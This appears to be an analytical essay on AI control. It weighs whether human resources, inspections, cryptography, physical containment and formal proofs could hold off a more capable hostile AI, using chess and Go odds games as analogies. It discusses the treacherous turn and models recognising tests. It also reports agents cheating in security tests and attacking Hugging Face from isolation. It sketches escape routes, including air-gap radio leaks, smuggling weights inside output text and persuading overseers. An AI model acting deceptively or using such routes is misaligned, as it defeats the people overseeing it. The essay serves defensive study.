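Unpredictability is an excellent defence in a simple game with known rules, but in a rich domain the defender usually cannot work out which moves to randomise between or how often to choose each. Go also has a result that each player can guarantee, and because the players hide nothing from each other, a fixed strategy can achieve it. But nobody can compute that strategy, and KataGo's losses show that even a superhuman program is far from it.

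*Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a work on training game-playing agents, found the same problem in a two-player fighting game. A program trained to exploit its opponents won more than half its games against every policy tested, so none of the policies was close to the guaranteed strategy. People could also beat some of the policies fairly consistently with simple tactics. By contrast, *AlphaExploitem* (2026) studied two very small versions of poker whose guaranteed strategies are known. Its program used the record of earlier hands to make large gains against flawed opponents, but only remained competitive against opponents that played the guaranteed strategies.

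Overseers can still use randomness without solving the whole game. If they inspect 5% of an agent's actions at random, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of 20 harmful actions, but only a 5% chance if the agent needs just one. The inspections work only if overseers can recognise the harm and the agent cannot tell which actions they will inspect.

### The treacherous turn

An agent that knows when people are watching can behave well only until they can no longer stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. Suppose developers test an AI system in a closed environment and plan to release it only if it behaves well. If its goals conflict with theirs and it understands the test, it has a reason to cooperate, because they would change it or switch it off if it misbehaved. A system with harmless goals would cooperate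 too, so the developers cannot use the test to tell the two apart.

How much the developers learn from a passed test depends on how likely a hostile system is to recognise the test. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a system is hostile, meaning that its goals conflict with theirs. A system with harmless goals passes every test, and a hostile one that cannot recognise tests fails one in ten. After 50 passes, the chance that the system is hostile falls to about 0.06%. If a hostile system would recognise and pass every test, the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes. If the developers think there is a 50% chance that a hostile system can recognise tests, 50 passes reduce the chance that the system is hostile to about 5%, and further tests of the same kind barely lower it.

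The turn can also happen without deception. The system in Arbital's story took out the rubbish because it had not yet thought of anything that served its goal better. Its good behavior was sincere, but the programmers could learn little from it about what the system would do with more options. Tests before release also cannot safely reproduce the situation that matters most, in which people can no longer intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "the gap between before and after", in a passage quoted in Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

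The main reply is that this argument proves too much. Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares it to a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists argue that suffering which looks pointless may serve a purpose beyond human understanding, so nobody can conclude that it is pointless. Bostrom similarly argues that safe behavior does not show that a system is safe. If a system can hide its abilities as well as its goals, Danaher argues, people should already wonder whether IBM's Watson or a self-driving car is biding its time. David Hume pointed out that past sunrises do not prove the sun will rise tomorrow, yet people sensibly carry on as if it will. Danaher suggests treating the treacherous turn the same way and continuing with cautious testing, but he also allows that Bostrom may be right and that people should be extremely careful about building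 such systems.

Danaher's reply works against the view that good behavior is never evidence of safety, but less well against the claim that it is weak evidence for certain systems. The sun does not behave differently when astronomers are watching, and Watson almost certainly could not have planned a deception, so their past behavior was informative. The argument for discounting good behavior applies only to a system that can recognise tests, has a reason to behave differently in them, and can do so consistently.

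Current models partly meet these conditions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which leading models, when asked, could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. Changing how strongly a model represents that it is being tested can change its behavior, but the size and direction of the effect vary by model. In one set of experiments, adding or removing a model's statements that it was being tested had little or no effect on its answers.

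None of this shows that a model is cooperating now in order to act against people later. The agents that cheated in cybersecurity tests are some evidence against this, since they misbehaved where reviewers could catch them. But if later models stop cheating in such tests, that alone will not show whether they have become more honest or better at recognising tests.

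## How far extra resources make up for a gap in skill

An AI system that turned against people would probably start with far fewer resources than they have. People own the computers it runs on and control the power stations and armies. How much this advantage would help them depends on how large a gap in skill it can offset. People can measure this in chess, where a much stronger player can make the game close by giving odds, which means starting with some pieces missing.

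In 2023 a blogger called titotal, whose Elo rating was about 1100, played chess against Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of 3549, with some of the engine's pieces removed. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* reports that titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and won two and lost two when it started without its two bishops. When Stockfish started without a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more to get a win, a success rate of about 2%. When only a knight was missing, Stockfish won every game.

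Titotal's method was to avoid blunders, leave nothing undefended and trade pieces at every opportunity. Chess teachers usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. A full army is then worth 39 points and an army without its queen 30, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. If the players trade all their knights and bishops, each side loses 12 points, and the ratio rises to 27 to 18, or 1.5 to 1. If they trade the rooks too, it becomes 17 to 8, more than two to one. Each trade also removes a piece that Stockfish could have used to set traps.

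These points do not explain all the results. Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, yet titotal did far better when Stockfish played without its bishops than when it played without a rook. Titotal attributes this to the rook starting in the corner and doing little until late in the game, so the two sides are effectively equal until then. By the time titotal's extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead. People would likewise benefit little from troops or factories that they could not use until an AI system had already gained ground.

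An advantage is also worth more to a skilled player. Titotal quotes an estimate by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster, typically rated around 2400). Kaufman puts it at about 600 points for a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, because the child will probably lose a piece by accident anyway. So the same extra resources make up for less of a skill gap when the player who has them is weaker.

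### An engine that plays for mistakes

Titotal's results also depended on the choice of engine. Stockfish chooses its moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly. In a lost position, every move loses against perfect replies, so Stockfish tends to pick whatever delays defeat the longest. Suppose it can play either a quiet move that loses in 60 moves or a trap that loses in 20 if the opponent sees it and wins if not. Stockfish will play the quiet move, even against somebody who would fall into the trap half the time. One commenter on titotal's post finds it hard to practise endgames against Stockfish, because its king runs away to put off checkmate when it should be helping with the defence. Another suggested training an engine on the huge record of online games to predict what a player of a given rating will do and set traps accordingly.

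Developers have since built something close to this from the engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela). They use a setting called contempt, which makes Leela expect weaker replies, and they have trained versions of it for odds games. According to the chess writer Matthew Sadler, finding the best moves matters much less in such games than creating and maintaining tension, and Leela often has to give up a couple of extra pawns to do so. It also avoids the trades that titotal looked for. Kaufman (2025) writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is.

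The title refers to Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, who played three matches against versions of Leela. He drew the match at queen odds, which was bullet chess, usually played with about a minute per player for the whole game. He lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2 (also reported in The Spectator's *Man and machine*, 2025). He then lost a blitz match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, and was surprised that the larger handicap had not helped him more. By the Elo formula, the knight-odds loss corresponds to a gap of about 340 rating points and the rook-odds loss to about 130, so getting rook odds instead of knight odds was worth roughly 200 points to him. That estimate comes from only 30 games, and Leela had faster hardware in the rook match.

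*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay by Titotal on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that losing a queen would reduce the chess engine AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to about 1500, and concludes that a grandmaster should reliably crush it. This may be true of AlphaZero, which wasn't trained to play at a handicap. But Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that by December 2025, a person needed to be nearly as strong as an international master just to break even in blitz against the version of Leela that starts without its queen. Titotal had measured how well one engine, Stockfish, coped with a handicap, and other engines can cope much better. A test of how today's AI systems perform at a disadvantage could underestimate later systems in the same way.

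### What extra time is worth

Blitz favors chess engines because people have little time to think. On 29 November 2025, strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play the engine Leela in slower games, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Wins and draws earned prize money. In the 31 games at rook odds, where Leela started without one of its rooks, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, although it moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Its opponents were rated from 1900 to 2463.

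Playing without a rook, Leela scored 22 points out of 31 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Under the Elo formula, this is the expected score for a player rated 2321, so that was Leela's performance rating. Most of its opponents were between 12 and 23 years old. Young players often improve faster than their ratings rise, so Leela may have played better than this figure suggests.

Every player who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97%. The chess website Lichess calculates this score by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's evaluations. The winners' high scores are partly a result of winning, since a player who starts a rook ahead and keeps that lead has made few serious mistakes. The losers' scores are more informative, because some players lost with an accuracy of 90% to 92%. Typically, Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent made one serious error,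 which brought the game close to even, and then won through a series of smaller errors by the opponent.

Leela had done much better at the same odds in blitz. Against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9. Its performance rating was 2909, which is 588 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero concludes that playing slowly is worth about 600 points to people at rook odds. The usual estimate for ordinary chess is about 500.

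However, this compares two very different groups of players, and Leela's results depend on its opponents. It treats them as strong enough to score 50%, so it often allows weaker players an early draw by repetition. Against the players in Jerusalem rated 2150 or higher, who were more likely to play on, its performance rating was 2417. With that figure, the value of slow play falls to about 490 points, close to the usual estimate. Even then, extra time is worth more than twice what Nakamura gained from having an extra rook instead of an extra knight.

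Slow play also helped the human at knight odds. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), a forum discussion, reports that grandmaster Joel Benjamin led 4 to 3 with one game left. In slow games, a player rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds, and one rated about 2400 at rook odds, according to Leela Chess Zero.

In March 2026 Kaufman, who helps run the project, offered $300 to the first titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela took over 86% of the points in the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman gave everyone an extra second per move. Grandmasters and international masters then played more than 400 games. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best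 blitz players, won the prize, with a total score of 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. The runner-up lost by 32 to 25.

Leela often aimed for closed positions, where it is hard for the opponent to make progress without giving back some of the extra material. Beating it took more than 70 moves on average. Kaufman suggests a Lichess blitz rating of about 2800 for this version. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, an earlier report by the developers, put the rating at about 2250 in somewhat slower games. The two figures are not directly comparable, but Leela seems to have improved a great deal with the same handicap. People improved with practice too, and Xiong credited his experience playing very fast games against the queen-odds version.

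### Who keeps playing

People have played over a million online games against the odds versions of Leela, but these games probably make it look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which charts the results by rating, suggests that people who start winning consistently stop playing or switch to harder odds, while those who keep losing carry on. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. A commenter adds that people may give up too readily because the games don't count towards their ratings. The post's guess is that these effects inflate its estimates of Leela's rating by a couple of hundred points.

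The win rate against Leela depends partly on when players stop playing. Suppose there are no draws, and half of the players at a given rating beat Leela in 70% of their games while the other half win 30%. If everyone plays equally often, the players win 50% of the games overall. If each of the better players stops after 5 games and each of the others plays 20, they win only 38% overall. By the Elo formula, this would make Leela look about 85 points stronger than it is.

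Some players do the opposite and stop only once they are ahead, which guarantees them a winning record. One commenter on the post lost the first few games at queen odds and kept playing until their overall score passed 50%, which took about 70 games.

The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems because everyone played two games for prize money. But the two players who won at rook odds in the first round moved to knight odds for the second, where both lost. The rook-odds results therefore include only one game from each of two of the players who had done best at those odds, and may slightly overstate Leela's strength.

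### A weaker player who knows one weakness

A weaker player can sometimes win without extra pieces. Before training the adversary that beats the Go program KataGo by capturing a ring-shaped group of stones, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another using only 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that this earlier adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind.

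The researchers gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing too soon, which stopped this attack completely. They then trained the second adversary with 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions a move, which was already far above human strength. When KataGo examined ten million, the adversary still won 72% of games. That much search takes over an hour a move on a good home computer. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

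*Human games*, a page of the project's website, records that Tony Wang, a member of the team and a novice at Go, beat the first adversary by over 250 points, and the second by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another. So the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and the professionals would certainly beat the novice. No set of Elo ratings can represent this cycle, because the ratings rank all players in a single order. They usually predict results well, but they can fail badly when one player has trained to exploit another.

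The adversary was much less effective against other programs. Another page, *Transfer*, reports that without retraining it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which are both superhuman. But people could learn the idea and adapt it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, beat the strongest program on a public Go server in 14 games out of 15. Although the program had both more skill and more resources, Pelrine won even after giving it a head start of nine stones, with which a top human player would almost never lose to anyone.

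In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on examples of the attack. After further training, the adversary still won 47% of games against a version released in May 2023. Tseng and colleagues found that a later version, with over twice as much of this training, also lost to a completely different trick, which gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. A new adversary using this trick won 91% of its games, though it did worse when KataGo searched more deeply. In the experiment with nine rounds of attack and repair, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, but this favours the defender only once somebody has found the attack.

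Overseers could look for weaknesses in an AI system in the same way, but finding this one took a great many games against copies of KataGo, and losing those games did no harm. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Overseers would need similar access to a hostile AI system, and would have to find a weakness before they needed to use it.

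A weakness is also useless to an opponent who can't steer the game towards it. In an April 2025 game against Leela, Stockfish treated a position as almost certainly won, although people can easily see that its pieces could not break through. The game was a draw, but Stockfish won the match. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* uses such positions to argue that an AI system could defeat people without being better than them at everything.

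### How far above people the skill can go

An amateur can beat a much better chess player who is missing enough pieces. Titotal uses this example to answer the argument that nobody can expect to win against a much more capable opponent, and that the details are therefore not worth discussing. Titotal concludes that there will always be some disadvantage too large for any intelligence to overcome, but does not claim to know what would be equivalent to a missing queen in a conflict with an AI system. Secret information, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. But a hostile system that people discovered early might still depend on them for electricity and computers, and might face the world's combined armies.

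Erik Hoel, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, goes further and argues that intelligence often matters less as strategy games become more complex, because outcomes become harder to predict and numbers matter more. In StarCraft, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies in real time, he thinks great human players could consistently beat a superintelligence that started 30 seconds late. He compares a lone AI system fighting humanity to a player with a single drone on a map the other side has already covered with bases.

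The odds games support titotal's general conclusion, but they are also a reason to distrust confident guesses about where the limit lies. Leela Chess Zero notes that for decades everyone thought an extra rook was obviously enough for a master to beat an engine in a slow game. Hoel's figure of 30 seconds is a similar guess, and he cites no games to support it. His comparison also assumes that the AI system starts with almost nothing. A reader replies that people may gradually hand over their decisions and much of the work to AI systems, which could then start with most of the map.

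Yudkowsky thinks the limit on skill is far above the human level. In his story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, believes he has learned every important idea in chess, so nobody can be better than he is. A visiting master beats him while playing two other people and editing an essay. Humman is equally sure that nothing could be much more intelligent than a human, but the story ends with mosquito-sized flying robots killing him and his neighbour Tessa. Tessa had pointed out that the brain has to fit through a woman's hips and run on about 20 watts, while a machine could fill a building, think thousands of times faster and share what it learned among many copies.

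Tessa's comparison is a good reason to doubt that human brains are close to the best possible. It does not show how much a better mind could accomplish with limited equipment, which is what titotal and Hoel are disputing. The robots in the story are effective because something has already built them.

The master also tells Humman that the possibilities of chess "are not as wide as the Earth", so one player can simply be better than another. He adds that Humman surely knows many other things that he does not. This complicates the comparison with chess, because a wider world leaves more room for skill beyond the human level but also gives the weaker side more chances to know something useful that the stronger side has missed.

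### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

A resource advantage may be less secure outside chess, because people can change sides. When Stockfish plays without its queen, titotal's pieces are worth 39 points and Stockfish's are worth 30. If Stockfish captures a rook, titotal still leads 34 to 30, but if the rook could defect, Stockfish would lead 35 to 34. An AI system that could persuade, bribe or deceive people might therefore overcome a handicap that would be hopeless in chess. Humans would also have to coordinate, whereas a single chess player controls all the pieces on their side. A commenter on titotal's post predicts that many governments would refuse to act even with solid evidence of a rogue AI system, and that others would get stuck in disagreements. However, people can recruit allies too, and titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI system under human control might help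 defeat a more intelligent one.

In chess, both players can see every piece. In a real conflict, people might not know how many copies of an AI system were running, or even that a conflict had begun. The system would also lack information, such as which computers its overseers were watching. It would probably have had little practice at escaping, since people would shut it down or restrict it if they caught it trying. Most of the people who beat engines at odds had plenty of practice. Titotal needed about 50 games to get one win at rook odds, and lost only some time with each defeat.

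Unlike chess players, either side in a real conflict could invent new weapons, and better technology has often mattered more than numbers. But inventing a weapon usually takes laboratories, materials and time for experiments, and people would control most of these at first.

Chess players also take turns, so an engine gains nothing by being ready before its opponent has moved. Outside chess, a faster AI system could act many times before people responded. People might then lose the benefit of extra thinking time that they get in slow chess, or the system might have it instead. This applies mainly to actions on computers, because thinking faster does not make concrete set or bacteria grow any sooner.

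Finally, an AI system might be able to wait for better odds, which a chess player cannot do. One commenter on titotal's post argues that a system with few resources would avoid an open fight, and would hide, find allies and build up its strength. People could turn it off if they caught it in the laboratory, but by the time it took an army to stop it, it would probably have copied itself elsewhere. On this view, the size of each side's forces would decide the outcome in very few situations. Another commenter thinks resources could decide whether the system escapes at all. Writing when GPT-4 was among the best models, this commenter noted that such models could talk to many people but had no access to their own weights, the numbers a copy would need to run. Most employees of the companies that built them could not have taken the weights either.

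## Defences that do not depend on predicting the plan

Extra resources help most when defenders can use them without knowing what their opponent intends. The designers of a messaging app, for instance, encrypt each message in a way they believe nobody can undo without the key, rather than trying to imagine everyone who might want to read it.

### Ciphers that come with a proof

The one-time pad, an old cipher, is secure against attackers of any intelligence. The sender and receiver share a secret list of random digits as long as the message. The sender adds the next digit on the list to each digit of the message and keeps only the last digit of each sum. If the result is a 7, the original digit could have been anything from 0 to 9, and seeing the 7 does not make any of these more likely than before. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that even unlimited computing power would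 not help an attacker read such a message.

The proof assumes that the digits are random, stay secret and are never used twice. During the Second World War, the makers of Soviet code pads printed some pages twice, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read parts of about 3,000 messages.

One-time pads are impractical for most of the internet, because strangers would first have to share a secret list as long as everything they planned to send. Public-key ciphers avoid this, but their security depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. In Michael Rabin's 1979 cipher, the receiver multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product, N. The sender writes the message as a number, squares it, divides by N and sends the remainder. Rabin proved that anyone who can recover messages from these remainders can also find the secret primes.

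To see why, suppose somebody has a machine that breaks the cipher by an unknown method, and N is 77. You pick a number at random, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77, so you give the machine 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The machine has no information about which one you picked, so half the time it will answer 32 or 45. If it answers 45, you subtract 10 to get 35. The largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, which is one of the secret primes. The answers 10 and 67 don't help, but you can try again with another number. After 20 tries, the chance of still not knowing the primes is less than one in a million.

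The proof holds no matter how the machine breaks the cipher, so it covers methods nobody has thought of, including any a superhuman AI system might invent. But it shows only that breaking the cipher is at least as hard as finding the primes, and nobody has proved that finding them is hard.

The proof also covers only attackers who see nothing but the remainders. An attacker who can trick the receiver into decoding a few chosen numbers can use the receiver as the machine in the proof and follow the proof's steps to find the primes. Cryptographers therefore specify what an attacker can see and do, but they can leave something out. In 2013 Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered secret keys from laptops by recording the faint sounds the computers made while decrypting messages.

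### The weaknesses found in 2026

Assuming that a problem is hard means predicting that no attacker will be good enough at mathematics to solve it. The evidence for that prediction is mostly that experts have tried and failed. This is weaker evidence when the attacker is more capable than those experts.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public.

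They had told the US government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move immediately to newer encryption. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and about algorithms in current use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had also been briefed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of public-key cryptography, needs replacing. His advice tells people what to replace without revealing which algorithms have the weaknesses.

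A replacement already existed because cryptographers had been preparing for a different threat. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, which would break Rabin's cipher and most other public-key cryptography. NIST began looking for alternatives in 2016, and in 2024 it published the first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. Otto reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that an executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the US government's deadline for switching from 2035 to 2030, and that Google was aiming for 2029. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, according to Whitehouse.

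Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), made with OpenAI and six other large technology companies, urges everyone else to switch as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The statement says the new standards rest on different mathematics from the old ones and do not share their weaknesses. People who prepared for quantum computers are therefore also protected from an attack they did not foresee, though this was partly luck.

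Switching does not protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple rule. Suppose an organisation needs y years to switch, its data must stay secret for x years, and somebody will be able to break the old encryption in z years. Some of the data is at risk if

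x + y > z

A hospital that takes three years to switch encryption methods and has to keep records private for 20 years is at risk from any attack on the old method that appears in the next 23 years. Digital signatures are easier to protect, because a forgery is useless once nobody accepts the old kind of signature.

The new standards could also have weaknesses. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a way for a quantum computer to attack lattices that have extra algebraic structure, as the ones in these standards do. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers, found the attack far from practical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations (a 302-digit number) would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The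 attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already impractical. Otto links the NSA's warning to these results, but the joint statement says the two are unrelated.

Other results from 2026 also had little or no immediate effect on security. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, but did not affect any system in use. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how quickly certain puzzles get harder as they grow. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Weakening an assumption about a hard problem does not necessarily break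 the ciphers that depend on it, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*.

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine two different ciphers so that an attacker must break both, and systems that let people replace a cipher quickly. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, welcomes attempts by AI systems to break ciphers. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in cryptography should come from its surviving rigorous attacks and adapting to new discoveries. This is reasonable, but a better model could still break a cipher that has survived attacks by today's models.

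The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), calls the current transition an ideal time for AI to get good at breaking codes, unless AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. He also mentions "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world in which public-key cryptography is impossible but people who already share a secret key can still encrypt messages. Even if AI systems broke every hard problem, people could still use the one-time pad.

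### Physical limits and the people inside them

Laws of physics are a firmer basis for a defence than hard mathematical problems, because people have tested many of these laws very precisely. A data diode, for example, is a cable with a laser at one end and a light sensor at the other. The sensor can't emit light and the laser can't detect it, so no data can travel backwards through the cable, however capable the software at the receiving end is. Overseers could use a data diode to give an AI system information without letting it send anything back through the cable.

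Disconnecting a computer from networks contains an agent only if the overseers know every other way it could send data out. In 2014 Mordechai Guri and colleagues showed that a program could turn a computer's video cable into a crude radio transmitter and send data to a phone up to seven metres away, at 13 to 60 bytes a second. Blocking that signal would require shielding the room, but overseers who didn't know that a video cable could transmit would see no reason to do so.

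A limit on the total rate at which data leaves a building can prevent some thefts even if some data still leaks out. If an AI system's weights take up a terabyte, copying them out at 60 bytes a second would take over 500 years, although a 30-character password would take half a second. Such a limit protects the weights without anyone having to know which channel a thief would use.

A popular system's output is harder to limit this way. A system that writes 1,000 words a day for each of 100 million users sends out about 600 gigabytes of text a day. If it could hide stolen data in 1% of that text and had an accomplice to collect the data, it could copy out a terabyte in less than six months.

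Cutting the power to a data centre stops every program in it, whatever they were planning. Overseers have to be willing to cut the power and know that no copies are running elsewhere. Limits that depend on software and alert staff are weaker. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running in an environment meant to isolate them, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner.

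A physically confined AI system could still persuade somebody to let it out. In a series of experiments that began in 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI system in text conversations with people who were sure they would never release one. They had to keep talking for about two hours and refuse to let it out. Three of the five gave in. This is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky never published the conversations and nobody's life depended on the result. But Yudkowsky is human, and a more competent AI system might be more persuasive.

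Overseers can reduce this risk by limiting how much they read. A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 125 bytes of information, about as much as a long sentence. Most of what people want from AI systems requires more information than that. Mathematics is an exception, because a single "yes" from a reliable proof checker can be very valuable.

### Checking an answer that nobody could have predicted

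On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take someone 197 days to read nonstop at one line a second. Nobody could have predicted those lines without finding the proof themselves.

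The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library certified that the proof was correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A proof checker only confirms that Lean's fixed rules allow each step, which does not require understanding why the proof works. One independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

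A proof checker offers the same protection whether a proof comes from an honest mathematician or a hostile AI system, as long as the checker has no exploitable errors. The Lean and Mathlib communities took precautions that would also make sense against a hostile author. They used several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

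As with the invariant subspace problem, people also had to check the statement being proved. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's library, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

For most plans, nobody can write a statement like this to check. Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to treat a city's water, and the overseers want proof that it is safe. They would have to define harm precisely, including how much of it is acceptable, to whom and over how many years. They would also need a mathematical description of everything relevant, from the chemistry of the pipes to what tired workers do on a night shift. A proof would show only that the plan is safe if that description is accurate.

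Engineers can do better with small pieces of software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and years of work by a team. AI systems can now write proofs with millions of lines, so the amount of work involved is becoming a much weaker objection to this approach.

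However, the seL4 proof assumed that the processor would work as expected. In 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a family of attacks in which one program extracts secret data from another by measuring tiny differences in how long operations take on the processor. Even a program that meets its specification can leak data this way.

Some researchers want to extend proofs to AI systems that act in the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that this is the only way to control very capable AI, because even a superintelligence cannot do what is mathematically impossible. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier would check a proof that the AI system meets the specification, or that the chance of the system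 violating the specification is below some limit. An untrusted AI system could write the proof, since the verifier would catch any mistakes.

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can model the physical world in enough detail to prove the claims people care about most. For example, engineers might be able to prove that the software in a DNA-printing machine will never start a job without digital signatures from two licensed laboratories. But they could not prove that nothing the machine prints will make anyone ill, because nobody has a complete model of how DNA affects the body. Supporters of formal verification reply that a model can be cautious and allow for a range of possibilities instead of describing the world exactly.

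A cautious model helps with facts that the people who wrote it know are uncertain, but not with facts they have never considered. The bank guards who did not know that fingers warm a keypad could have had a valid proof, within a model that left out heat, that nobody outside the bank could learn the code. An agent that knows more than the people who wrote the model can look for what they left out.

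When a plan has no formal specification, overseers have to rely on judgement. AI systems that debate each other may help them, as the next section discusses.

### Recovering from attacks and using AI to prevent them

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that policy should aim mainly at resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their example is phishing. When someone asks an AI model to write a persuasive email, the request usually doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browsers and banks' security checks are better placed to stop the fraud, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

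Resilience limits the damage from an attack, though it does not guarantee that the attack will fail. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers at a cost of $1 million a day, backups that cut the repair time from 30 days to two save $28 million, however the attacker got in. The hospital needs to know which services must keep running, and it needs copies of its data that the attacker cannot reach, because criminals who demand ransoms often destroy the backups first.

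Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to help defenders find and repair weaknesses, as earlier automated tools have done. Companies are already trying to use it this way. In August 2026, more than 100 of them warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also wrote that AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

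Finding and repairing flaws works better when the defender's tools are at least as good as the attacker's. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender's AI system finds 90, which the defender repairs. An attacker with the same system will probably find nothing new, but an attacker whose better system finds nine of the remaining ten has nine ways in. Defenders are therefore safest if they get the best systems first and install repairs quickly, though quick repairs are hard for hospitals and water plants with old equipment.

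AI systems that advise everyone may help attackers too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise they split it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If an AI system tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender's average share rises to three quarters. If it tells both players, each gets half again.

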